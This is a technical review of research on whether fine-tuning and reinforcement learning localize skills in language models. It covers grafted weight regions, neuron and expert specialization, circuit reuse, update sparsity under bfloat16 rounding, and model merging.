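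When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2 or QNLI alone with AdamW, they found no sparse region that performed well. Small regions reappeared when they added a penalty on the total size of the weight changes:

L(θ) + 0.001 × Σ |θ(tuned) − θ(pre)|

Penalizing every change to the parameters tends to keep those that contribute little near their pre-trained values. A penalty on the weights had a similar effect in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), where it made one skill easier to remove from a small network trained on artificial tasks.

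Even without the penalty, the eight-task network's regions overlapped little and helped only similar tasks after training with AdamW. The team speculates that having to do well on several tasks encourages a network to localize its skills. If so, instruction tuning would be a more promising source of modularity than task tuning, but the multi-task network also saw more data, and the comparison involves only one small model. For a single task, supervised fine-tuning with the most common optimizer did not produce a small region by itself.

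### Follow-ups on other models

Panigrahi and colleagues repeated their single-task experiments on the smallest GPT-2 model and again kept over 95% of tuned accuracy, but they needed regions five times as large, with 0.05% of the parameters. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, then simplified the mask learning by minimizing

L(θ(pre) + σ(S) ⊙ Δ) + λ Σ σ(S)

Here Δ is the full weight change, and λ is the penalty for keeping a parameter in the mask. Masks that kept 1% of the parameters recovered more than 99% of the fine-tuned performance. For most pairs of tasks, the regions selected by the masks shared less than 5% of their combined parameters, whereas two random regions of this size would share about 0.5%. The regions for sentiment tasks overlapped by more than 10%, and fine-tuning had moved their shared parameters in nearly the same direction.

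Unlike the 2023 study, He and colleagues combined regions from separate training runs. They added the regions from 12 fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-base to one pre-trained network, averaging the weight changes where regions overlapped. The combined network scored 0.759 on average, compared with 0.811 for the 12 separate models and 0.563 for a simple average of all their parameters. Trimming the weight changes therefore made them much easier to combine.

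The advantage was smaller in GPT2-XL, a larger language model. The three separately tuned models had a mean score of 0.411, compared with 0.367 for the combined regions and 0.344 for the simple average. One of the three tests, MMLU, has four answer options per question, so guessing would get about 25% right. Even the separately tuned model got only 27.3% right, so that test could hardly detect a lost skill.

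Grafting whole types of component has given mixed results in newer models. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and replaced only its attention output projections, the matrices that combine the results of the attention heads, with those from a version tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The number of problems it solved on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from two to six, compared with seven for the tuned version. Replacing the feed-forward weights instead lowered the number to zero.

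The same graft brought no notable improvement at 7 billion parameters. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalization parameters of the two larger models no longer matched, but moving those as well did not help. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, training only the output projections, the normalization parameters and the input and output embeddings. It scored 0.367 on AIME, the same as full fine-tuning, and 0.520 on a set of hard science questions, where full fine-tuning scored 0.591. So these parameters can learn much of the skill, but full fine-tuning might still store it elsewhere.

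### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

A region is sufficient if its weight changes alone give the pre-trained network the skill. It is necessary if undoing only those changes makes the tuned network lose the skill. Grafting tests only whether a region is sufficient, but the skill is separable only if the region is necessary.

A search for a small region that is sufficient for a skill can succeed even if the skill has no particular location. Suppose 1,000 weight changes each push the network one unit towards the right answer, and 100 units are enough. Any 100 of the changes are then sufficient, but no set of 100 is necessary, because removing it leaves 900 units.

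Something similar happens in real models. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, randomly deleted each weight change from fine-tuning with probability p and multiplied the remaining changes by 1 / (1 − p). At p = 0.9, each remaining change becomes ten times larger, so the expected total effect on each neuron's input stays the same. The models ranged from BERT and RoBERTa-base to a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model, and they generally lost little performance with 90% of the changes deleted. Some of the largest lost little even with 99% deleted.

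If a random tenth of the weight changes is usually enough, then ten non-overlapping tenths should each be able to produce the skill after this amplification, so no single tenth is the place where fine-tuning stored it. Without the amplification, performance fell noticeably when Yu and colleagues dropped 30% or 40% of the changes. The method also requires the changes to be small. It worked when they were mostly within 0.002 but failed after further pre-training had produced changes of around 0.03.

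Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found another kind of redundancy. They used AdamW to fine-tune five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to answer factual questions. They then restored the pre-trained values of the parameters that had changed most. Undoing up to 90% of the updates did not reduce accuracy, and in some cases improved it by more than 10%. The largest weight changes were therefore unnecessary for this task, although factual questions mostly test what a model learned in pre-training.

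In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) warn that a subnetwork found after training may not be the only part of the model that can produce a behavior. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, then tried to reduce the finished weight change to a smaller part that preserved the refusals. They used gates that switch whole rows and columns of weight changes on or off, and could close only 28% to 34% of the gates before the refusals were damaged. This method is much coarser than selecting individual parameters, but the result gives no sign of a tiny region. The team obtained much smaller regions only when they also retrained the weights.

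| Study | Tuned model | Weight changes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | 0.01%, learned mask | Over 95% of tuned accuracy |
| He and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | 1%, learned mask | Over 99% of tuned performance |
| Yu and colleagues | Various, up to 70B | 1% to 10%, random and amplified | Usually little loss |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, up to 70B | As little as 10%, largest changes removed | No loss, sometimes a gain |
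| Lin and colleagues | One 8B model | 66% to 72% of gates open | Refusals preserved |

To test whether a skill depends on part of a network, researchers usually disable whole components instead of undoing weight changes. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off small sets of attention heads severely damaged particular skills, while switching off certain other heads damaged many skills. So parts of a trained model can be necessary for a skill, but this experiment does not show whether fine-tuning or pre-training made them necessary.

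### Finding a skill or training it

The search for a mask uses labeled examples and gradient descent, as fine-tuning does, so it could teach the network something instead of only finding what fine-tuning had stored. *Piggyback* (2018) used this effect on purpose to adapt a fixed image network to new tasks by learning which weights to switch off. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) applied the idea to language models.

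Masks can also improve models that have already been fine-tuned. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, froze a fully tuned Llama 3.1 8B and used the same training data to learn which weights to remove. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 59.6 to 65.6, while a random mask lowered it to 58.8. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, used a much simpler method on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Switching off up to three selected attention heads raised its accuracy on new arithmetic questions from 70.4% to 83.5%.

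Some evidence suggests that grafting mostly finds what was already in the fine-tuned network. On SST-2, the grafted and fully tuned networks gave the same answer 95.3% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two networks with these accuracies would agree about 86% of the time. Many of the grafted network's mistakes therefore seem to come from the tuned network, though both could also fail on the same examples because those examples are hard.

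He and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because one version of their method simply keeps the 5% of parameters that changed most during fine-tuning, without learning a mask. When they combined these regions from the 12 language models, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.759 they got with learned masks. Regions of about 5% can therefore contain much of a skill even when no mask is trained to find them.

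For regions of 0.01% of the parameters, the mask search may still be creating the skill rather than locating it. At that size, the parameters that moved most performed much worse than the learned mask in Panigrahi and colleagues' tests, so the search contributes a lot. A useful control would be to learn a mask for one task over weight changes from an unrelated task. If that graft also acquired the skill, the skill would be coming from the mask. Lepori and colleagues ran a similar control by searching for subnetworks in randomly initialized networks.

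### What the network could already do

Even a region that is both sufficient and necessary for a skill might not contain all of it. RoBERTa-base could already classify about 78% of film reviews correctly before fine-tuning, and the SST-2 graft relies on whatever made that possible. In He and colleagues' study, most of the selected parameters belonged to the normalization steps. These parameters can strengthen or weaken signals that many other parts of the network compute. Fine-tuning could therefore store a small adjustment to a skill that is computed throughout the network.

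Yu and colleagues likewise conclude that supervised fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities that pre-training created. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) adds support by comparing different fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 base models. The channels (positions in the internal activations) that changed most for a given ability were largely the same across versions, so the base model probably helps determine where the changes go.

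The selected parameters may also serve other purposes. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no subset of parameters can isolate an ability from general features, because individual weights contribute to several features. If so, changing even a few weights for one task would disturb others. The grafts that helped only related tasks do not refute this, because a task can use some of the grafted parameters without benefiting from the graft.

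Grafting uses the pre-trained network only as the base to which weight changes are applied. It doesn't measure how modular that network already was, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning made a skill more separable.

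## Does instruction tuning sharpen the specialization of neurons and experts?

Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem. In most such comparisons, tuning changes how active the model's parts are, or how strongly they influence the answer, but the model still uses largely the same parts. None shows that the neurons or experts of a large language model became more specialized, although one found a small separable part in a network trained on artificial counting tasks.

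Many of these studies compare a released base model with its chat version, so they measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and any later training. When researchers fine-tuned a model themselves, the results reflect supervised fine-tuning alone.

### Neurons that respond to instructions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, compared the base and chat versions of four models. They used 1,200 instructions in six categories: classification, code, general questions, text generation, mathematics and summarization. For each neuron n and instruction I, they calculated

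p(n, I) = tokens of I on which n is active / all tokens of I

A neuron that is active on 18 of an instruction's 20 tokens scores 0.9. For each instruction, the team called the highest-scoring neurons "instruction-specific" and compared the base model's list of them with the tuned model's. The table shows how much the two lists overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, which Han and colleagues also used.

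| Model | Lowest overlap of any category | Highest overlap of any category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.44 | 0.59 |

If the two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.38 means that they share 55% of their neurons, and 0.62 means 77%. More neurons also met the threshold in the tuned models. In Llama 2 7B, the additional neurons were mainly in the early and late layers, judging by one code instruction and one mathematics instruction. Zhang and colleagues interpret them as a sign of greater specialization.

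But a neuron gets onto an instruction's list by being active often, regardless of what else activates it. A neuron that is active on nearly every token of every text would be on all 1,200 lists. Longer lists therefore show that more neurons are frequently active, which could even mean that the network has become less selective.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of code tokens and 20% of summarization tokens before tuning, and on 90% and 50% afterwards. It may now qualify as a code neuron, but the gap between the two tasks is still 40 points, so the higher activation doesn't show that the network has become more modular. Even a wider gap would show only that the neuron responds more selectively. To find out whether the model relies on it more for code than for summarization, researchers would have to switch it off, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

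They found that, in the tuned models, two instructions from the same category shared more neurons than two from different categories, especially in classification, summarization, code and mathematics. This is some evidence of specialization. If tuning had sharpened it, the difference between same-category and different-category overlap would be larger in the tuned models than in the base models, but they reported this difference only for the tuned models.

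### Experts barely change

Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model whose router picks four of 60 experts for each token. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each expert in each layer processed the tokens of an instruction, then correlated these rates before and after tuning. The average correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 in all six categories, where 1 would mean the rates rose and fell together perfectly. They also listed the five busiest experts for each category, and 25 of the 30 entries were the same before and after tuning.

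Instruction tuning therefore hardly changed which experts this model used. The tuned version used more similar experts for instructions from the same category than for instructions from different categories. Since the rates changed so little, most of that difference probably existed before tuning. The experts could still have changed internally while processing the same tokens, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the neurons inside them contributed more to the improvement than the routing did.

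### Training one community of modules

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked at much larger parts. Their modules are whole weight matrices, four in each layer's attention sub-layer and three in its feed-forward block. They used four steps to group these modules by the skills that depend on them.

1. GPT-3.5 labeled the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the cognitive skills that each one requires, from a list of 53.
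2. For each dataset, the team removed the model's least important weights and recorded how much of each module remained. They multiplied the remaining share by 1 minus the change in accuracy. A module that kept 80% of its weights while accuracy changed by 10 points would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
3. They combined the two sets of numbers to link skills to modules:

   link(skill, module) = Σ questions requiring the skill × importance of the module

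The sum runs over all datasets. Two modules are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same skills. An algorithm then sorted the modules into communities with strong internal connections. Its results vary from run to run, so the team ran it 100 times and combined the groupings.

The communities had different mixtures of skills, but most modules also had strong connections to other communities. When skills were grouped by the modules they relied on, the groups matched the usual categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition about as well as chance, scoring between −0.05 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Han and colleagues scored 0.78 on the same kind of scale when they grouped tasks by neurons. Much of this difference may come from comparing whole weight matrices with individual neurons. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains in the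 same middle and late layers, so a weight matrix can serve several domains even if its individual neurons do not.

The pattern was similar in the base version of Llama 2, the chat version, and Vicuna, which other developers had tuned on user conversations. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that instruction tuning made the communities more distinct.

Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on datasets that matched the skills of a particular community. They compared four conditions:

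- training only the modules in the matching community
- training an equally large random set of modules
- training all the modules
- no further training

The first two conditions are a coarse form of sparse fine-tuning, and the third is close to full fine-tuning. Training the matching community changed the weights most but gave no higher accuracy than training randomly chosen modules. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy. The team concludes that the models' skills depend on interactions across the network and that training one community does not produce functional specialization.

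However, the random sets were an unusually demanding comparison, because the team replaced each module in the community with one of the same type from one or two layers away. Neighboring layers often do similar work, so a community with a real function could still have little advantage over these replacements. The skill labels are also a weak point, since a mistake by GPT-3.5 could match a dataset with the wrong community.

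The result shows that a large weight change need not have a large effect on performance, as Ye and colleagues also found when they undid most of the updates without losing accuracy. Heads whose weights change by similar amounts can also differ in importance. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compares several versions of a model that learns from linked tables. In every version, the weight changes were spread almost evenly across eight attention heads. In one version, though, a single head accounted for about 39.5% of the damage when the researchers switched the heads off one at a time, compared with 12.5% if all eight had mattered equally. Researchers can therefore use weight changes to decide where to look for specialization, but not to establish that it exists.

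### Sparse features in Gemma 3 1B

A model can also change internally in ways that a simple comparison of activations misses. Chopra looked for such changes with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as computer code or a polite refusal.

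Chopra fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. Three copies were each trained on 2,000 examples of one task, and the fourth was trained on 50 examples of calling software tools. The table gives the cosine similarity between activations before and after training, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Task | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
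|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

An example shows how both sets of numbers can be right. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 that almost every text produces, plus one feature with a strength of 2. Fine-tuning switches that feature off and another one on, so the activation changes from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2). The cosine similarity is 100 / 104, or 0.96, because the constant component is much larger than the features. If the dictionary leaves out the constant component, the features change from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and their similarity is 0.

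Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, then pushed the original activations in those directions to see which features switched on or off. In every task, these included features with no apparent connection to the training data, such as features for trivia about particular people and places. Code features were the largest group at layer 22 for both sentence inference and mathematics, although neither dataset contains code. For mathematics, this may not be a coincidence, because Armstrong and colleagues found that models rely on code neurons to solve word problems.

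These percentages rest on very few features. The 40% for code in sentence inference is four features out of ten, and the 25% in mathematics is five out of 20. Chopra also reports that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, affected three times as many features at layer 7 as at layer 22 (30 versus 10). But the method keeps ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these counts mean only that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

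The study covers a single small model that Google had already instruction-tuned, so it measures the effect of additional task tuning. The dictionary was trained on the model before this additional tuning and was not updated afterward. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the old dictionary can only represent it as a mixture of old ones. A similarity of 0.557 therefore shows that the activations changed in ways the dictionary captures, but not whether the tuned model's features are more or less specialized.

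Counting specialized features would not answer the question either. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports more tool-specific features in a 270-million-parameter base model than in its instruction-tuned version. But steering the base model (pushing its activations in a chosen direction to change its behavior) was ineffective.

### Fine-tuning often reuses existing circuits

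Some of the best evidence on what fine-tuning preserves comes from studies of circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform one task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one box.

They found 72 attention heads that could do this as well as the whole model, with each remaining head's output replaced by its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. One version was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

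| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit kept between 88% and 97% of the tuned models' accuracy, whereas random sets of heads scored almost zero. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits again in the two arithmetic models, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each, which included most of the original heads. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism and added heads to it. The larger circuits do not suggest that the skill became more concentrated, but the team did not test whether the added heads also mattered for other tasks.

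Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning added a more separable mechanism to a small network. The team pre-trained the network to count letters, with very few examples of counting the letter b. They then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had one more b than a, so it could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

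After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition a "wrapper" around an existing ability. Fine-tuning created this separable part, but the artificial task made such a shortcut possible.

The team also trained small language models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. In one version, 44% of stories still had a twist after fine-tuning. Just 30 steps of training to include twists raised that to 81%. In a model that had never learned to write twists, the same 30 steps raised the share from 12% to 31%. The ability to write twists had apparently survived fine-tuning, even though the model used it less.

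These results may depend on the model already having a relevant ability. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose five types of mathematics problem on which the pre-trained models did badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and looked for the circuit at several points during training. The circuit's components mostly stayed the same, but its connections changed two to three times as much as its components on the three tasks the paper highlights.

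This suggests more reorganization than Prakash and colleagues found, but components look more stable than connections partly because of the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so components would look more stable even if the connections changed at random. Wang and colleagues also found that combining the circuits for addition or subtraction with those for multiplication or division approximated the circuit for problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 well. This is some evidence that circuits are composable, but it does not show that fine-tuning made them more so.

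### Base and tuned models in 2026

More recent comparisons mostly indicate that instruction tuning adjusts parts the base model already has. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines attention heads that represent the requested task in words. Base models from three families already had such heads, in largely the same places and with comparable effects on the output. For most tasks, the instruction-tuned versions had more of them.

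*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks at why models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect before and after tuning, 0.117 and 0.118. Across all the early heads, effects grew by about a third. The average effect of the ten early heads that were strongest after tuning rose more, from 0.051 to 0.116, but choosing heads this way exaggerates the increase.

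Individual neurons seem less stable than heads. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models shared only 8.5% to 29% of their 200 most important neurons for a task. A model has far more neurons than heads, and many may have nearly equal effects, so small changes in those effects could replace much of a top-200 list. The low overlap shows that the most important neurons changed, but the new ones could be as specialized as the old ones or less so.

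*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it measured the roles of attention heads and switched heads off in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Each prompt states something false, such as that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then asks the model to complete the same sentence, so the model can either follow the prompt or rely on its memory. The base models followed the prompt in 65% to 87% of cases, compared with 22% to 37% for the instruction-tuned versions.

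Despite this large change in behavior, the most important heads were mostly the same, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82. The overlap between the most important connections was lower, at 0.39 to 0.61. The team also gave each head a score for its role:

S = (pull towards prompt − pull towards memory) / (|pull towards prompt| + |pull towards memory|)

A head that favors only the prompt scores 1, and one that favors only memory scores −1. If a head's pull is 3 towards the prompt and 1 towards memory, it scores 0.5. After tuning, most heads kept nearly the same score, and only two or three per model switched between favoring the prompt and favoring memory. Specialization would have risen if tuning had moved many heads towards 1 or −1.

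Pandere and colleagues then disabled the five heads that most favored the prompt by replacing each head's output with an average. The last two columns compare the resulting drop with how often each model originally followed the prompt.

| Model | Drop in base version (points) | Drop in tuned version (points) | Share lost in base version | Share lost in tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 10 | 46% | 38% |
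| Qwen2.5-3B | 41 | 12 | 64% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 | 34 | 95% | 92% |

Disabling random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect on average. Disabling the targeted heads caused much smaller drops in the tuned models, mainly because those models already rarely followed the prompt. As a share of the original rate, the drops were similar but slightly smaller after tuning, so following the prompt did not become more dependent on these heads. The team did not measure how disabling them affected other tasks, so it is unclear whether the heads became easier to separate from the rest of the network.

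## What do dense and sparse weight changes show about modularity?

Supervised fine-tuning keeps most of a model's existing circuits but changes nearly all of its parameters. Reinforcement learning, another common stage after pre-training, seems to change only a minority of them. Much of this contrast comes from low learning rates and the way computers round numbers, so it may not mean that reinforcement learning trains a distinct part of the network while supervised fine-tuning does not. Models with sparse weight changes are also not reliably easier to combine.

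### How many parameters change

In reinforcement learning, a model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. To compare this with supervised fine-tuning, researchers measure update sparsity, which is the share of parameters that training leaves unchanged:

update sparsity = 1 − (changed parameters / all parameters)

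A run that changes 1.4 billion of a model's 7 billion parameters has an update sparsity of 80%. In the runs compared here, every parameter was free to change, so the sparsity was a by-product of training. Sparse fine-tuning instead imposes it with a mask.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues) compared publicly released models from before and after each stage of training. It counted a parameter as unchanged if its value had moved by no more than 0.00001. The choice of this fixed tolerance can greatly affect the update sparsity, which is the share of parameters counted as unchanged. One model's update sparsity was 96.0%, but only 71.8% with a tolerance 1,000 times smaller.

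*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, which in effect checks whether a weight's stored value is exactly the same. Its figures for reinforcement learning are lower, but the gap remains large.

| Study | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 6% to 15% | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.6% to 18.8% | 36% to 92% |

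The training data seems to matter more than the type of training. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers, after filtering out the wrong ones. This left 91.2% of the parameters unchanged in one model and 69.4% in a version that repeated the process. So supervised fine-tuning can produce dense or sparse changes with the same loss formula. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the paper counts it as reinforcement learning. It left only about 7% of the parameters unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

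### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighboring values is roughly 1/128 of the weight, so rounding to the nearest value removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight.

For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.02 / 256 = 0.00008, which is 26 times larger than a change of 0.000003. The closest value to 0.02 that bfloat16 can store is 0.020020, and the next one up is 0.020142. Adding 0.000003 to the stored weight gives 0.020023, which rounds back to 0.020020.

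These are realistic numbers. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.000003, which is also the typical size of one Adam step. The median weight in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same.

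Many training programs preserve these small changes by keeping a second, 32-bit copy of the weights. In the example, the 32-bit copy records each change of 0.000003, and the bfloat16 weight jumps to its next value after 21 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the number format during reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

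| Number format | Share of weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, coarser rounding) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The same training steps therefore look dense or extremely sparse depending on the number format. The changes lost to rounding can also greatly affect performance. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning and tested it on 64 logic puzzles. With 32-bit weights, its accuracy rose from 17% to 84% after one step. With bfloat16 weights, it was still 19% after three steps.

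### What rounding does not explain

Learning rates account for some of the difference in how sparse the weight changes are in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates, because large steps make it unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared.

Rounding can also hide changes in supervised fine-tuning. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) studies training that updates bfloat16 weights directly, without a 32-bit copy. It argues that, at low learning rates, the share of weights that change is proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate would then halve both the size of each attempted change and the number of weights that change.

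It is less clear why training on a model's own answers produces sparse changes. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the model already gives these answers a high probability, so its parameters need to change little. But Adam and AdamW adjust for gradient size, so a small but consistent gradient still produces a step of normal size, and high probability alone would not explain the sparse changes. The gradients might instead keep changing direction and cancel out, or the runs might have used lower learning rates.

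Sparsity over a whole run is also hard to explain by rounding alone when training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. A thousand changes of 0.000003 in the same direction add up to 0.003, enough to move the weight in the example by about 25 stored values. If a weight has the same stored value after a long run, its changes must have mostly canceled out or been unusually small.

Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the sparsity as a byproduct of reinforcement learning's bias toward changing certain positions in the weight matrices. They compared five models that other developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed positions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When the team rotated the weights without changing what the model computes, the overlap fell to chance.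 This suggests that the favored positions depend on how the starting model's weights happen to be arranged.

### Why a sparse change is not a module

If the changed parameters formed a module for the new skill, training on another skill should change a different set. The overlap that Zhu and colleagues found is evidence against this, as are the results of Mukherjee and colleagues. When they varied the random seed, data and training method together between two runs, 59.1% of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Which parameters change therefore depends at least as much on the starting model as on the skill.

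The changes are also spread throughout the network. Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed parameters, except for the normalization parameters, which hardly changed. Even in a mixture-of-experts model, where separate blocks could in principle learn separate things, Hu and colleagues found that 98% of the experts' weight matrices changed in each of ten consecutive steps, and only 14 of about 3,070 did not change at all.

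The strongest evidence that the changed parameters form a meaningful subnetwork is that training can succeed when only those parameters are updated. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which parameters had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the training from the same starting model with all the others frozen. The resulting models matched the models from the first runs in 94.0% and 90.5% of their parameters and scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on average. The changed parameters were therefore enough to learn the skill, as were the small grafted regions that Panigrahi and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning. But the experiment did not test whether those parameters also serve other skills.

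A sparse weight change can affect several tasks, while a dense one may affect just one. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where task A uses the input (1, 1) and task B uses (1, −1). Changing only w₁ changes the output for both tasks, but increasing both weights by the same amount changes the output only for task A.

| Weight change | Effect on task A | Effect on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: w₁ rises by 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
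| Dense: both weights rise by 0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |

The dense and sparse changes have the same effect on task A, but only the sparse one affects task B. Counting changed parameters can't reveal this difference because it doesn't account for how those parameters act on each task's inputs.

### Merging models

One way to test composability is to merge separately trained models. Researchers call the weight change from training on one task a task vector, τ. Merging adds several task vectors to the starting model, usually after multiplying them by a scaling factor α:

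θ(merged) = θ(pre) + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

With two models and α = 0.5, this is the average of their parameters. If Ansell and colleagues' argument for sparse fine-tuning applies here, sparse task vectors should merge well.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers merged pairs of publicly released models and tested them on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH. The table shows the accuracy of each original model and of the merged model produced by simple averaging.

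| Pair of models | Test | Original models | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 7B | GSM8K | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% |
| | MATH | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 7B | GSM8K | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% |
| | MATH | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1.5B | GSM8K | 60.1%, 76.6% | 70.1% |
| | MATH | 40.8%, 57.2% | 45.3% |

At 7 billion parameters, merging made the reinforcement-learning models worse than the untuned model, which scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. The merged supervised model beat both of the models it was made from on GSM8K. Its MATH result is less impressive than it looks, because one of those models had lost 26 points in fine-tuning and merging only brought the score back to the untuned level.

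The supervised results were also mixed in the smaller models. With all four merging methods, the merged model scored below the average of the two original models on MATH. One original had an update sparsity of 60%, which is unusually high for supervised fine-tuning. The study shows that sparse changes can merge badly, but its two supervised pairs are too few to establish that dense changes generally merge well.

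### Conflicting results on merging

Reinforcement learning did better in a more controlled experiment. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on five tasks, mainly starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and merged them in pairs. Depending on the merging method, the supervised models lost 18% to 22% of their performance on average, while the reinforcement-learning models lost 7% to 17%.

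Wu and colleagues mostly merged mathematics models from different developers, whereas Ren and colleagues merged models for different tasks and controlled the training themselves. Either difference could affect the result.

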